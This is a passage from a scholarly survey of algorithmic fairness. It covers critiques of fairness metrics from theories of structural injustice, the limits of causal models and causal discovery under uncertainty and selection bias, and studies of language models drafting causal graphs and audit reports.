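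Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies Young's objection to fairness metrics, most of which, including counterfactual comparisons, concern the distribution of material goods, such as jobs, or computational ones, such as accurate predictions. Kasirzadeh's main example is Mandy, a badly paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she cannot afford to rent elsewhere. The company also supplies the software that allocates bank loans. Under public pressure, it makes the software satisfy equality of opportunity, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. Kasirzadeh expects the debt to leave her worse off in the long run, and concludes that the fairness of the loan is largely irrelevant while the company keeps making housing unaffordable.

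Counterfactual fairness would not help Mandy either, because a man with her income and two children might have lost his home in the same way and received the same loan. Her example is a good reason not to judge a company by its loan decisions alone, but a weaker objection to causal models in general. A model of the whole city, including the company's hiring, rents and evictions, could predict that the loan would harm her. Kasirzadeh wants fairness assessments to include the "dynamic and compounding causal elements of injustice", which would require a model like this.

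But the model would not determine who ought to act. Kasirzadeh adopts Young's account of responsibility, which concerns what people can do to change an unjust process, not who deserves blame for it. How much someone should do depends on their power over the process, their privilege, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. These considerations may point to different people. The company has the most power over rents, Mandy and her neighbours have the greatest interest in lowering them, and a tenants' union may be best at organising. An analyst could estimate how much each would achieve, but dividing the burden between them is a moral and political decision.

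Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, reach a similar conclusion about medicine. They describe how inequality enters at each stage of building a medical AI system:

- Choosing a problem: in the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people.
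- Collecting data: American records contain many white patients with private insurance and far fewer uninsured Black and Hispanic patients.
- Choosing what to predict: the designers of one widely used algorithm measured patients' needs by the cost of their care. Black patients received lower scores, because less money had gone into treating them.
- Using the system: a rich hospital may treat its output as a second opinion, while a hospital with few doctors may have to rely on it.

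Lin and Chen criticise statistical parity. A causal analysis could detect the mistake about costs if the graph had separate variables for illness and spending. But fairness criteria can only assess predictors that already exist. If researchers build a good tool for cystic fibrosis and none for sickle cell anaemia, the cystic fibrosis tool may pass every test. Lin and Chen also mention a health-tracking app that left out menstruation, which implied that women's health did not matter, although the app made no decision about anyone. They therefore think the goal should be a more just social structure, which may mean not using AI in some areas.

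### Equal treatment and getting enough

Kasirzadeh assumes that fairness metrics express ideals of distributive justice, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) doubt even that in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* A theory of distributive justice usually states how to divide benefits among individuals. Egalitarians want equal shares, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and supporters of maximin want the worst-off person to have as much as possible. No real system achieves its ideal exactly, and Hertweck et al. argue that group fairness criteria test whether the departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group than another.

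A distribution can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a whole class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to the few students from one group and a B to everyone else. Most grades are right, but all the errors harm the same group. A bank that tosses a coin for each loan treats groups alike but ignores whether the applicant deserves it. And if only 1 per cent of each group has enough to live on, the groups are equal although almost everyone is destitute. Hertweck and colleagues call uneven errors "structural injustice", but note that Young meant something else by the term.

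Their argument is about group criteria, but one of their examples shows that it also applies to counterfactual fairness. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies. This division is counterfactually fair, because nobody would have received more as a member of another group. A lottery for eight full doses is also counterfactually fair and saves eight people. The criterion gives no reason to prefer the lottery, so an analyst also needs a view about what people should receive.

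### Which cases are alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) object to how algorithms reach decisions, not only to the results. They start from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. In their example, a lender uses an algorithm that predicts defaults accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple who live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. A fourth applicant is just as likely to default but has not suffered comparable injustice. The algorithm compares only their risk, so it treats all four alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is unjust, because the fourth applicant's case differs from the others in a morally relevant way.

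In one causal graph, structural injustice affects both the facts on a loan application and the applicant's risk of default. The lender's data contain no variable for the injustice. As long as the injustice persists, the lender's predictions remain accurate without that variable, so testing their accuracy would not reveal that it is missing.

The argument succeeds against statistical criteria, which use only group membership, decisions and outcomes. Suppose two members of the same group would both repay a loan, but only one of them grew up in the redlined district. If the lender approves only one, the results for demographic parity and equality of opportunity are the same whichever applicant it chooses.

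Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also apply their objection to causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, where it is only partly right. Let an applicant's credit score be X = U − 3S, where S is 1 if injustice has held her back and 0 otherwise, and suppose all four applicants score 5. Then U is 8 for the mother and the couple and 5 for the fourth applicant, so the model does distinguish the cases as they want. But counterfactual fairness requires the lender to respond to this difference only if S is an effect of the protected attribute. If the couple are white and race is the only protected attribute, the criterion permits the lender to refuse them, just as it permitted a college to use the low score of the boy in the poor district. An analyst can avoid this result by treating S itself as a protected attribute.

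Another of their objections is that formal methods often treat disadvantages as a sum. They cite an example by the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, in which Black women are more likely to have paid work than either white women or Black men, because they are under economic pressure to take it and employers consider them suitable for domestic service. Suppose that 80 per cent of white men, 60 per cent of white women, 65 per cent of Black men and 70 per cent of Black women have jobs. Subtracting one penalty of 20 points for being a woman and another of 15 for being Black predicts a rate of 45 per cent for Black women, which is far too low. But a causal equation need not be a simple sum. With F = 1 for women and B = 1 for Black people,

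employment rate = 80 − 20F − 15B + 25FB

fits all four figures. The objection therefore counts against additive equations, not causal models in general. Even so, an analyst who treats employment as a benefit would read the extra 25 points as an advantage for Black women, when in Jenkins's story they result from poverty and stereotypes.

A complete model would still leave open which differences ought to matter. All four applicants are equally likely to default, so if a lender approves three of them because of S, somebody has to bear the cost. People may also disagree about who has S = 1. Suppose the fourth applicant lost his savings gambling, after years of advertising aimed at people like him. Whether he too is a victim of injustice depends on what companies may do to their customers, and estimating the effect of the advertising would not settle that.

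Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want human decision-makers to deliberate about such questions. A loan officer should not treat a high risk score as a verdict on what an applicant deserves. She should consider other options, such as a lower interest rate or social services, and ask whether a refusal would harm this applicant more than another. If she cannot tell how far injustice has affected someone, she should give that person the benefit of the doubt. They argue that this caution need not cause delay and preserve existing injustice, because an officer can suspend judgement about a person and still approve the loan. They still see a use for causal models, since they think that estimating the effect of structural injustice would help people control for it and choose reforms.

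### Redress in place of fairness

*The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) argues that attempts to make algorithms fair keep failing, and that the goal should instead be repair and redress, which it calls algorithmic reparation. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) had criticised fairness methods for assuming that society already rewards merit except where human prejudice or faulty statistics interfere. One of its examples is a hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of data about its mostly male workforce. Even after Amazon removed gender from the data, the tool gave lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. A reparative hiring tool would use gender openly to raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In criminal justice, a reparative tool might require a higher risk score before classifying a Black defendant as dangerous. If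 no version of a system can reduce inequality, Davis, Williams and Yang think institutions should stop using it.

They leave out causal criteria, which were not yet widely used, and refer readers to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's critique. The omission matters because counterfactual fairness is closer to redress than the methods they discuss. It allows a model to use the protected attribute openly, and it corrects for the points a student lost because of her group. But it does not require anyone to improve her school or compensate her for what she missed.

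Legal reparations usually require an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a proven link between them. *Algorithmic Reparation* drops this requirement because structural harm rarely has a clear source. That extends redress to many more people, but makes it harder to determine how much they lost and who should pay. A formal method for redress would have to estimate the harm and predict whether a remedy would work.

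Lohia and colleagues (2022) attempted both for American housing in *Beyond Fairness*. To estimate the harm, they compared neighbourhoods that a federal agency had given its lowest grade in the 1930s with better-graded ones nearby. In the 1940s, the ten-year return on buying a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the lowest-graded areas. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the neighbourhoods might explain some of this, and that historians disagree about how far the agency's maps influenced lending.

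One study examined a possible remedy, a programme in Evanston, Illinois, that offered $25,000 for housing costs to eligible Black people with personal or family ties to the city between 1919 and 1968. It used mortgage data from 2020 to model lenders' decisions and calculate how much extra down payment would have turned each refusal into an approval. In Cook County, which includes Evanston, Black applicants who could not get a conventional loan at a good rate would have needed an extra $33,289 on average, and $25,000 would have been enough for only 27 per cent of them. The data did not include credit scores or people who had never applied.

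But $33,289 is the amount needed to satisfy a lender, not an estimate of what redlining cost anyone. By this measure, a family that lost a great deal but can now get a mortgage would receive nothing. So and colleagues also cite 2019 figures that put median wealth at $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans, a gap of $161,000. The right sum depends on whether the purpose is to help people get mortgages, return what redlining took from them or close the wealth gap. Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking* that philosophers dispute the definition of reparations itself. A causal model can help estimate the cost of each aim, but people have to choose among the aims by moral and political judgement.

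### What defenders of formal models can answer

Defenders of formal models can reply that people who decide without a model face the same questions but hide their answers. A loan officer who judges how far injustice has held an applicant back is estimating a causal effect. She has to imagine the applicant in other circumstances and decide which circumstances count. Without an equation, it is hard to check whether she would judge the next applicant the same way. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves assume that decision-makers, who would be the ones deliberating, are more likely to have biases that fit existing injustice than biases that oppose it.

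This reply succeeds against anyone who would replace models with unaided discretion, and it shows that formal methods are not alone in needing moral premises. But an officer can listen to an applicant and take into account circumstances that nobody foresaw, which a fixed set of variables does not allow. Her mistakes also affect only the people she deals with, whereas a bank may apply a faulty model in every branch.

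A related defence is that a model makes moral assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them. Kusner and colleagues tied their assumption about free will at Berkeley to a particular pathway in a graph, so Oneto and Chiappa could reject it and write a formula for the alternative. An admissions committee that had merely promised to respect applicants' choices would have given its critics less to dispute. An analyst can meet the concern of Hertweck and her co-authors in the same way, by stating which theory of distributive justice she accepts. For example, she might aim to give five units of medicine to as many people as possible.

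Making assumptions explicit only partly answers Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, who fear that formal methods obscure the effects of injustice. Readers can dispute an arrow in a graph, but they may not notice a missing variable, such as the number of places that Berkeley funded in each department. A variable's name can also mislead them, as "criminality" might in the model of police stops in New York. And assumptions written as equations are explicit only to people who can read them, so most tenants and defendants would need someone to explain the model in ordinary language.

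A causal model can also include power and participation as variables. Since legal aid helped many tenants in the Bronx avoid eviction, an analyst could add legal representation to a model of evictions like Mandy's. She could compare cities where tenants have seats on housing boards with cities where they do not. This is a good answer to the claim that formal methods have to ignore power.

A causal model answers Young's objection to domination less well. Suppose a kind landlord evicts nobody but never consults his tenants, while in another building nobody is evicted because the tenants vote on the rules. An analyst who measures only evictions would find no difference between the buildings, although the landlord's tenants depend on his goodwill. She could add a requirement that tenants have a vote, whatever its effects. The model's equations could then help her check whether a policy meets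 the requirement, but the reason for imposing it would be moral.

Participation also matters in building the model, because someone has to choose the variables, the pathways to call unfair and the alignment that defines race. *Algorithmic Reparation* recommends that the people a system affects help to design it. One of its examples is Data for Black Lives, an American network of activists and engineers that was reportedly training former prisoners in data science so they could help reform criminal justice. Including a variable for tenants' votes does not give tenants a role in designing the model or a say in whether a landlord or a court should use it.

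## How far data can settle which causal model is right

People who agree about what would be unjust may still disagree about which causal model is correct. Suppose a model has an arrow from the quality of a district's schools to its pupils' test scores. Parents' income, which nobody recorded, might explain both. The causation might run the other way, if high scores attract rich families who then improve the schools. Weak pupils may have left before the test, so the data cover only those who stayed. The test might also measure practice with its format more than learning.

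Different evidence reduces each of these four kinds of uncertainty. In the table, "sensitivity analysis" means recalculating a verdict under a range of assumptions about something unknown. It shows how much the uncertainty matters but does not reduce it.

| Uncertainty | Would more records of the same kind help? | What would reduce it | What sensitivity analysis can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved common causes | No | Measuring the cause, or giving out places at good schools by lottery | How strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the verdict |
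| Direction of arrows | For some arrows only | Knowing which came first, or an experiment that changes one variable | Whether the verdict is the same in both directions |
| How people came to be in the data | No | Records of the people who are missing | How the verdict depends on what the missing people are like |
| What a variable measures | No | A second, independent measurement | How large an error would change the verdict |

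### Two models that fit the same data

Even without these problems, an analyst may be unable to work out what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose 40 per cent of the members of a disadvantaged group pass an exam, compared with 60 per cent of non-members. Suppose also that everyone has a background factor U, a whole number from 1 to 10, and that each number is equally likely in both groups.

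- Model 1: non-members pass if U is between 1 and 6, and members pass if U is between 1 and 4.
- Model 2: non-members pass if U is between 1 and 6, and members pass if U is between 7 and 10.

Both models reproduce the pass rates exactly, and would still do so if it were possible to run an experiment that assigned people to groups at random. But they differ on the probability that a member who failed would have passed as a non-member. In Model 1, her U is between 5 and 10, and she would have passed only with a 5 or a 6, so the probability is one third. In Model 2, her U is between 1 and 6, so she would certainly have passed. This is why Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that part of any counterfactual model is conjecture.

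In Model 2, four in ten members of the disadvantaged group pass only because they belong to it, which is far-fetched. If the analyst assumes that disadvantage never helps anyone, the answer for the member who failed must be one third. But this assumption comes from beliefs about how disadvantage works, and the pass rates would be the same even if it were false.

The problem is less serious for structural injustice than for counterfactual fairness. Both models imply that the group's pass rate would rise from 40 to 60 per cent if membership stopped making a difference. Young located structural inequality in the outcomes of many people, so a reformer may need only this average. But the four uncertainties in the table also affect averages.

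### Arrows that could point either way

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph from data by algorithm. Many of these algorithms look for variables that become unrelated once we hold others fixed. Suppose that mortgage refusals and school budgets are related across a state, but not among districts with the same house prices. Three graphs fit this pattern equally well:

- refusals → prices → budgets
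- refusals ← prices ← budgets
- refusals ← prices → budgets

Data on more districts would not distinguish the three graphs unless the analyst also assumed something about the form of the equations. Yet reducing refusals would raise school budgets only in the first graph, and raising budgets would increase house prices only in the second. The data rule out a fourth graph, in which refusals and budgets both influence prices and have no other connection, because refusals and budgets would then be unrelated across the state. To choose among the other three, an analyst could look at what happened to house prices after a court ordered the state to give some districts more money.

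Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so researchers increasingly test whether a fairness verdict holds across many of them. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) draw repeated random samples from a data set and run a causal discovery algorithm on each. For every graph that fits a sample equally well, they estimate equations and calculate how often changing the protected attribute would reverse a classifier's decision. The spread of results across the graphs gives a margin of error.

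They applied this to the Adult data, 48,842 American census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With no background knowledge, the audit suggested that the classifiers did not discriminate by sex, but the margins of error were wide. They then required age, race, sex and native country to come before education and work in the causal order. With this rule, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The arrows in the algorithm's output were less certain overall, however, because the rule excluded some that had been rated highly certain but made no sense.

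Background knowledge can also make a wrong estimate look precise. In simulated data, when Valério and colleagues specified only that the protected attribute came first in the causal order, changing that attribute reversed about 60 per cent of one classifier's rejections. When they instead ruled out an arrow from the protected attribute to one of the two features, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent, with a margin from 0 to 5 per cent. A narrow margin therefore means that the graphs the analyst allowed give similar results, which may be because she excluded the correct graph.

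Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, sort the variables into definite effects of the protected attribute, definite non-effects and possible effects, rather than listing every graph. They then calculate the least and greatest unfairness that any combination of the possible effects would imply, and adjust the predictions to keep the greatest within a limit. On the Adult data, this reduced measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043, while accuracy fell from 78.7 to 75.3 per cent. Because nobody knows the true graph for these data, they measured unfairness against one picked at random from the graphs their discovery algorithm could not distinguish. The result therefore shows that the method works with ambiguous arrows if the rest of the learned graph is right.

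Another approach is to learn a less detailed causal graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) uses one whose nodes are clusters of variables, which is much easier to estimate. This graph supports a fairness criterion based on interventions, which does not require knowing what would have happened to a particular person. An analyst who put income, savings and employment into one cluster would not have to decide how they affect one another, but she could no longer judge the pathways between them separately.

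### People who are missing from the data

The law school survey leaves out everyone who never applied to law school. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this omission can make the counterfactuals wrong even if every arrow in the causal graph is right.

Suppose that 300 men and 300 women could take the entrance exam. In each group, 100 would score 4, 100 would score 6 and 100 would score 8, so sex makes no difference to scores. All the men apply, but social pressure keeps the 100 women who would score 4 from applying. The average score is then 6 among male applicants and 7 among female applicants. A standard causal model fitted to the applicants will estimate that being a woman adds 1 point. A predictor that corrects for this supposed effect treats a woman who scores 8 like a man who scores 7, so she loses a point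 because social pressure kept other women from applying.

Selection can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose the same pressure lowers every woman's score by 1 point, to 3, 5 or 7, and the women who would score 3 don't apply. The remaining women average 6, the same as the men, so the model shows no effect of sex.

In the usual kind of model, the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. For such a model to give the right counterfactuals, male and female applicants must be as comparable as if a coin toss had decided their sex. Let S = 1 for people who are in the data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic assume that sex is close to random in the general population, and prove that the applicants are comparable only if, for every set of observed facts x,

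P(S_{A←a} = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_{A←a′} = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

Each side divides a person's chance of being in the data by the average chance for the group. In the first example, a woman who scores 8 would certainly apply, and would also have applied as a man. But only two thirds of women apply, while all men do, so the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1. The condition holds for a complete census or a random sample of the population. Otherwise it holds only if the effects of selection happen to cancel.

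Analysts can sometimes prove that the condition fails. Women make up 33 per cent of the Adult records but were about 51 per cent of the population, so a woman was 0.475 times as likely as a man to be included. If the condition held, no woman, whatever her characteristics, could have had more than a 47.5 per cent chance of inclusion. But the people who compiled the data kept every census record that met fixed rules, such as positive working hours, so women who met them were certain to be included. So no model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals about sex for these data. The confident audit by Valério and colleagues used such models, and its margin of error covers uncertainty about the graph but not this problem.

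If the condition fails, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to a standard model is guaranteed to satisfy only demographic parity among the people in the data. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic leave race out of their analysis because they think it is unreasonable to assume that race is nearly random, even in the whole population. Children of different races are born into families with different wealth, education and neighbourhoods. Adding the parents' race to the model, as Kusner and colleagues suggested, raises the same difficulty one generation back.

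### Hidden causes and faulty measurements

In one version of the law school model, undergraduate grades influence LSAT scores. Private tutoring might raise both, but the survey did not ask about it. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate how much harm such an omission could do:

1. Fit a model without the hidden cause, and use it to build a counterfactually fair predictor.
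2. Fit a second model in which the background factors behind grades and LSAT scores have a correlation p.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and scores would have been with a different race, and feed them into the predictor.
4. Average the squared differences between the actual and counterfactual predictions, then repeat for other values of p.

Data usually cannot reveal p, the correlation that a hidden common cause creates between the unexplained parts of two variables. "The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding" therefore calculates how large p would have to be for the unfairness to become unacceptable, and leaves experts to decide whether so strong a hidden cause is plausible. With more than two variables, an algorithm searches for the set of correlations that would cause the most unfairness. Statisticians reasoned similarly when they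 considered whether an unknown factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on the law school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from job satisfaction and similar measures. At every level of confounding they tried, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than predictors that ignored the causal model. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they scored those predictors by their distance from the fair predictor's output, which treats that output as the correct standard. In both tests, the hidden causes linked the other variables to one another but not to race. Yet the history of segregation could link a person's race to her scores through her family's wealth, and selection can create such links too.

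Measurement error poses a similar problem, because more data from the same source may not correct it. Suppose that 10 per cent of people in each of two districts commit an offence, and the police record half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. The recorded rates are then 5 and 2.5 per cent. Another ten years of police records would only make these misleading figures more precise, but an anonymous survey might reveal the difference in recording. Without a survey, an analyst could assume that the police record between a quarter and a half of offenders in the second district, and conclude that the true rate there is between 5 and 10 per cent.

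*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) presents a general tool for calculations like this, which can also combine several errors. The paper applies the tool to common measures of parity between groups on 14 standard data sets, and finds that even minor flaws in the data can greatly alter the results. This matters for causal methods too, since they start from the same data.

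### Satisfying several models at once

If nobody can establish which causal model is right, an analyst might try to be fair under all the plausible ones. Russell, Kusner and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017, took up this idea the same year in *When Worlds Collide*. They point out that requiring exact fairness in several models may leave only predictors that give everyone the same result.

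Suppose group membership lowers a student's score by 2 points in one model and by 3 in another. A member who scores 6 would have scored 8 as a non-member under the first model and 9 under the second. A predictor that is fair under both models must therefore give non-members who score 8 and 9 the same prediction. Applying the same reasoning to a member who scores 7, it must also give non-members who score 9 and 10 the same prediction. Repeating this for every score shows that everyone must get the same prediction.

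Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference ε. For a prediction f(x, a), they require in every model that

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε.

If the college assumes a loss of 2.5 points and predicts half of the corrected score, the member who scores 6 gets a prediction of 4.25. As a non-member she would get 4 in the first model and 4.5 in the second, so the predictor is fair to within ε = 0.25 in both models. Their algorithm minimises prediction error plus a penalty for differences larger than ε, summed over the models. They reject the simpler method of building a fair predictor for each model and averaging the results, because the average could be very unfair to someone in one or even all of the models.

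The method protects people only against errors on which the candidate models differ. In a test on COMPAS, a set of Florida court records used to predict reoffending, the two models differed in several causal arrows, but both contained unobserved factors called "juvenile criminality" and "adult criminality" that did not depend on race. If poverty or policing makes these factors differ by race, both models are wrong in the same way, and satisfying both does not correct the error. A published review from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, also objects that the method needs a finite list of candidate models and that the paper does not explain where to get one.

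### Three graphs from the Adult data

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard causal discovery procedures on the same variables from the Adult data and looked for pathways from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

- PC starts by connecting all the variables and removes connections between those that are unrelated once others are held fixed. It found a direct arrow from sex to salary, and several indirect pathways through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and working hours.
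- GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the graph fits. It also found a direct arrow from sex to salary, but no pathway from race.
- FCI resembles PC but allows for unobserved common causes. The only pathway whose direction it could fully determine ran from marital status to salary, which left the effects of race, sex and age unresolved.

An auditor who ran only GES might report that race does not affect salary, when she would know only that GES found no pathway among these variables. The three results are not equally credible, and Zanna and colleagues do not claim that they are. PC and GES can draw more arrows partly because they assume no hidden common causes, which is hard to believe about American incomes. Analysts may also be able to remove some of the ambiguity by adding uncontroversial facts, such as that a person's job does not determine her sex at birth.

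Zanna and colleagues worry about how much authority an institution gives to such findings, for instance when it cites one to justify doing nothing about a gap in pay. "Causal humility", as they define it, has four requirements:

- Disclosure: analysts state the assumptions and omissions that could change the verdict.
- Contestability: other people can challenge the verdict if a defensible alternative model contradicts it.
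- Indeterminacy: "unresolved" is an acceptable result, provided that the analyst explains what is unresolved and what evidence might settle it.
- Proportionality: the strength of a claim matches the evidence for it, and the institution explains how the remaining uncertainty affected its decision.

They propose recording this information on a "Causal Card" that accompanies an audit. The card states the exact claim and the decision it concerns, the models considered, the important assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds in alternative models. It also classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records what the institution did in response. On their card for the Adult data, no pathway from sex or race to salary is stable across all three procedures, so they advise against using one procedure to claim categorically that a discriminatory pathway does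 or does not exist.

A company could exploit this caution by calling every unwelcome finding unresolved. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want to approve a system and emphasise it when they want to delay a remedy. They answer that uncertainty about serious harm can justify precaution, so a lender might have to suspend a doubtful system while it investigates. But the card does not determine who has to bear the burden of waiting. They also give no general rule for which alternative models are plausible enough to count, and they have not tested whether auditors would use the cards well.

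### What a missing arrow can mean

The Adult data contain no variables for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so none of the three procedures could have shown these as causes. The pathway that PC found from sex through working hours to salary can also mislead, because the graph has no variables for the constraints that Okin described, such as unpaid care. It therefore represents a social arrangement as a fact about how many hours individual women work.

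A process can also be missing from a graph because it affects everyone in the data equally. If one funding rule applies to every district in a state, no algorithm can detect its effect from a single year of that state's records, because the rule does not vary within them. An analyst would need data from other states or from years when the rule was different. The most pervasive features of a society may therefore be the hardest to find in its data. Residents or a language model might suggest which processes are missing, but someone would still have to collect data on them.

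Finally, two effects may cancel each other out. Discovery algorithms usually assume that this does not happen, but Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic note that some policies exist to offset another effect. Suppose that bad schools lower the scores of a group's members by 2 points, and a tutoring programme for the group raises them by 2 points. Group membership and scores are then unrelated, so an algorithm such as PC would remove the arrow between them. If the state ended the programme because the graph showed no disadvantage, the group's scores would fall by 2 points.

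## Using AI to model social structure

A causal discovery algorithm uses only the numbers in a data set, so its results would not change if an analyst renamed school funding and mortgage refusals X and Y. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can also draw on what people have written about schools and mortgages. Researchers now use language models to propose causal graphs, write up fairness audits, generate a version of a person's record with a different race, and simulate whole populations. In most tests of these uses, nobody knows the true answer, so the meaning of a high score depends on what the researchers compared the output with.

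### Proposing causal graphs

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) gave five language models the names of the variables in twelve fairness problems, such as hiring, lending and university admissions. The models were told only which variable was the protected attribute, and saw no data. They had to pick out the background variables, which the protected attribute does not affect, and put the rest in causal order. In the lending problem, ethnicity was the protected attribute, age was a background variable, and the expected order was income, repayment history, credit score and loan approval. A fixed rule then added an arrow from each variable in the order to every later one. Each model answered each problem five times, with the names listed differently each time, for a total of 300 answers.

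| Model | Whole graph matches | Pairs of variables in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | 11.7% | 45.8% |

Okanović and colleagues describe all twelve reference graphs as reviewed assumptions, so the scores measure the model's agreement with those assumptions, not truth about society. Two of the graphs came from the researchers' other experiments. They wrote the other ten for this test, starting from drafts that a language model had helped produce, so some of the agreement may come from language models having similar tendencies.

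GPT-6 Astra's nine mismatches all came from two problems, and the researchers consider its answers to both defensible. In the first, a graph of American workers, the researchers put weekly hours before type of employer, since the hours people can work may limit where they find jobs. Astra put the employer first, which makes sense if employers set the hours. The second problem was about a website that removes posts, with the author's language as the protected attribute. In the reference graph, the content of a post is an effect of language. Astra made content a background variable in three of its five answers, which makes sense if "content" means the message someone had in mind before writing.

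This choice can decide whether the website passes a fairness test. If content is an effect of language, counterfactual fairness restricts how the website may use it. If content is a background variable, the website may use it freely under the lemma about non-descendants, even if speakers of one language lose far more posts.

The test could not show whether a model would identify missing variables either, because the models had to use exactly the variable names they were given. The lending problem has no variable for an applicant's district or for earlier loan refusals there, so even a perfect answer would describe only one applicant at a time. A better test for structural injustice would leave out a variable that sociologists consider important and record whether a model suggests adding it.

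Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, used artificial data so that the correct causal graph was known. They drew a graph with the 15 variables of the Adult data and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income, and generated records from it. A hidden factor representing privilege raised education, working hours and investment gains. Their method queries a language model about one pair of variables at a time, choosing the next pair by the strength of the association in the data, the model's confidence and the number of earlier queries.

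The new method found 17 arrows, about 79 per cent of which were correct, but it recovered only 46 per cent of the true arrows. Querying a language model about every pair of variables recovered 81 per cent of the true arrows, but two thirds of the 69 arrows it produced were wrong. Only the new method found both direct arrows to income without adding a false one from age.

A real audit would be harder, because Zanna and Sano tuned their method by comparing its results with the true graph, which an auditor does not have. Their published rules for the artificial data also allow a high income only to people of one sex and one race, a much stronger effect than in any real labour market. And since they based the graph on earlier research, a language model trained on the same research could reproduce the graph even if that research was wrong about American incomes.

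A graph can also be mostly right and still give the wrong answer about fairness. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to draft three complete graphs, merge the best two and edit the result. One of their tests used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. Over five runs, their method missed, added or reversed 9.4 arrows on average. The same model made 13.0 such errors when queried one variable at a time and 17.8 when queried pair by pair.

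Yet the most accurate method lost the pathway from sex to the test score in every run. In four of the five runs, its final graph had no arrows from sex, so an auditor would have calculated an effect of exactly zero. Across the three methods, the verdict on the effect of sex differed from the reference verdict in 12 of 15 runs.

The editing step caused much of the problem. Every first draft had at least one arrow from sex, and in four runs at least one remained after merging. The model was then told to delete weakly justified arrows, and in three of those four runs it deleted every arrow from sex. Editing still improved the graphs on average. Nagesh and colleagues suggest keeping arrows from protected attributes unless the model gives a reason for deleting them. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and the study examined only one pathway. But with any model, losing one arrow out of 19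 can remove the entire effect an auditor wants to measure while barely changing an accuracy score.

### Writing reports and counterfactual records

In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) use a language model only in the last step of an audit. Their tool, FairMind, uses formulas to calculate direct and indirect effects, and GPT-5-mini turns the figures into a report. For comparison, they gave a language model the raw records of 395 school pupils. It miscalculated the total effect of gender on passing an exam and misdescribed the role of study time. It also processed 15,150 tokens (short pieces of text), while FairMind processed 5,673. This was a single example, and a model that can write and run its own code might have got the arithmetic right.

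The correct answer here is whatever the formulas give once the user has labelled the other variables as mediators or confounders. A mediator lies on a pathway from the protected attribute to the outcome, and a confounder is a background variable associated with both. Two of the paper's examples from the Adult data show how much these labels matter.

| | One example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
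| Confounders | Education | Family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap between men and women in the rate of low income | about 19 points | about 17 points |
| Estimated effect of sex | about 16 points directly | about 0.5 points in total |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second set of labels that there is no substantial discrimination. Both sets of labels are doubtful. FairMind draws arrows from confounders to the protected attribute, but education does not determine a person's sex. The family relationship variable has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so holding it fixed comes close to holding sex fixed. The instructions restrict GPT-5-mini to the variables and figures it receives, which discourages it from inventing results but also from warning the reader about the labels. A language model could be more useful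 to an institution if it criticised the labels before anyone calculated an effect.

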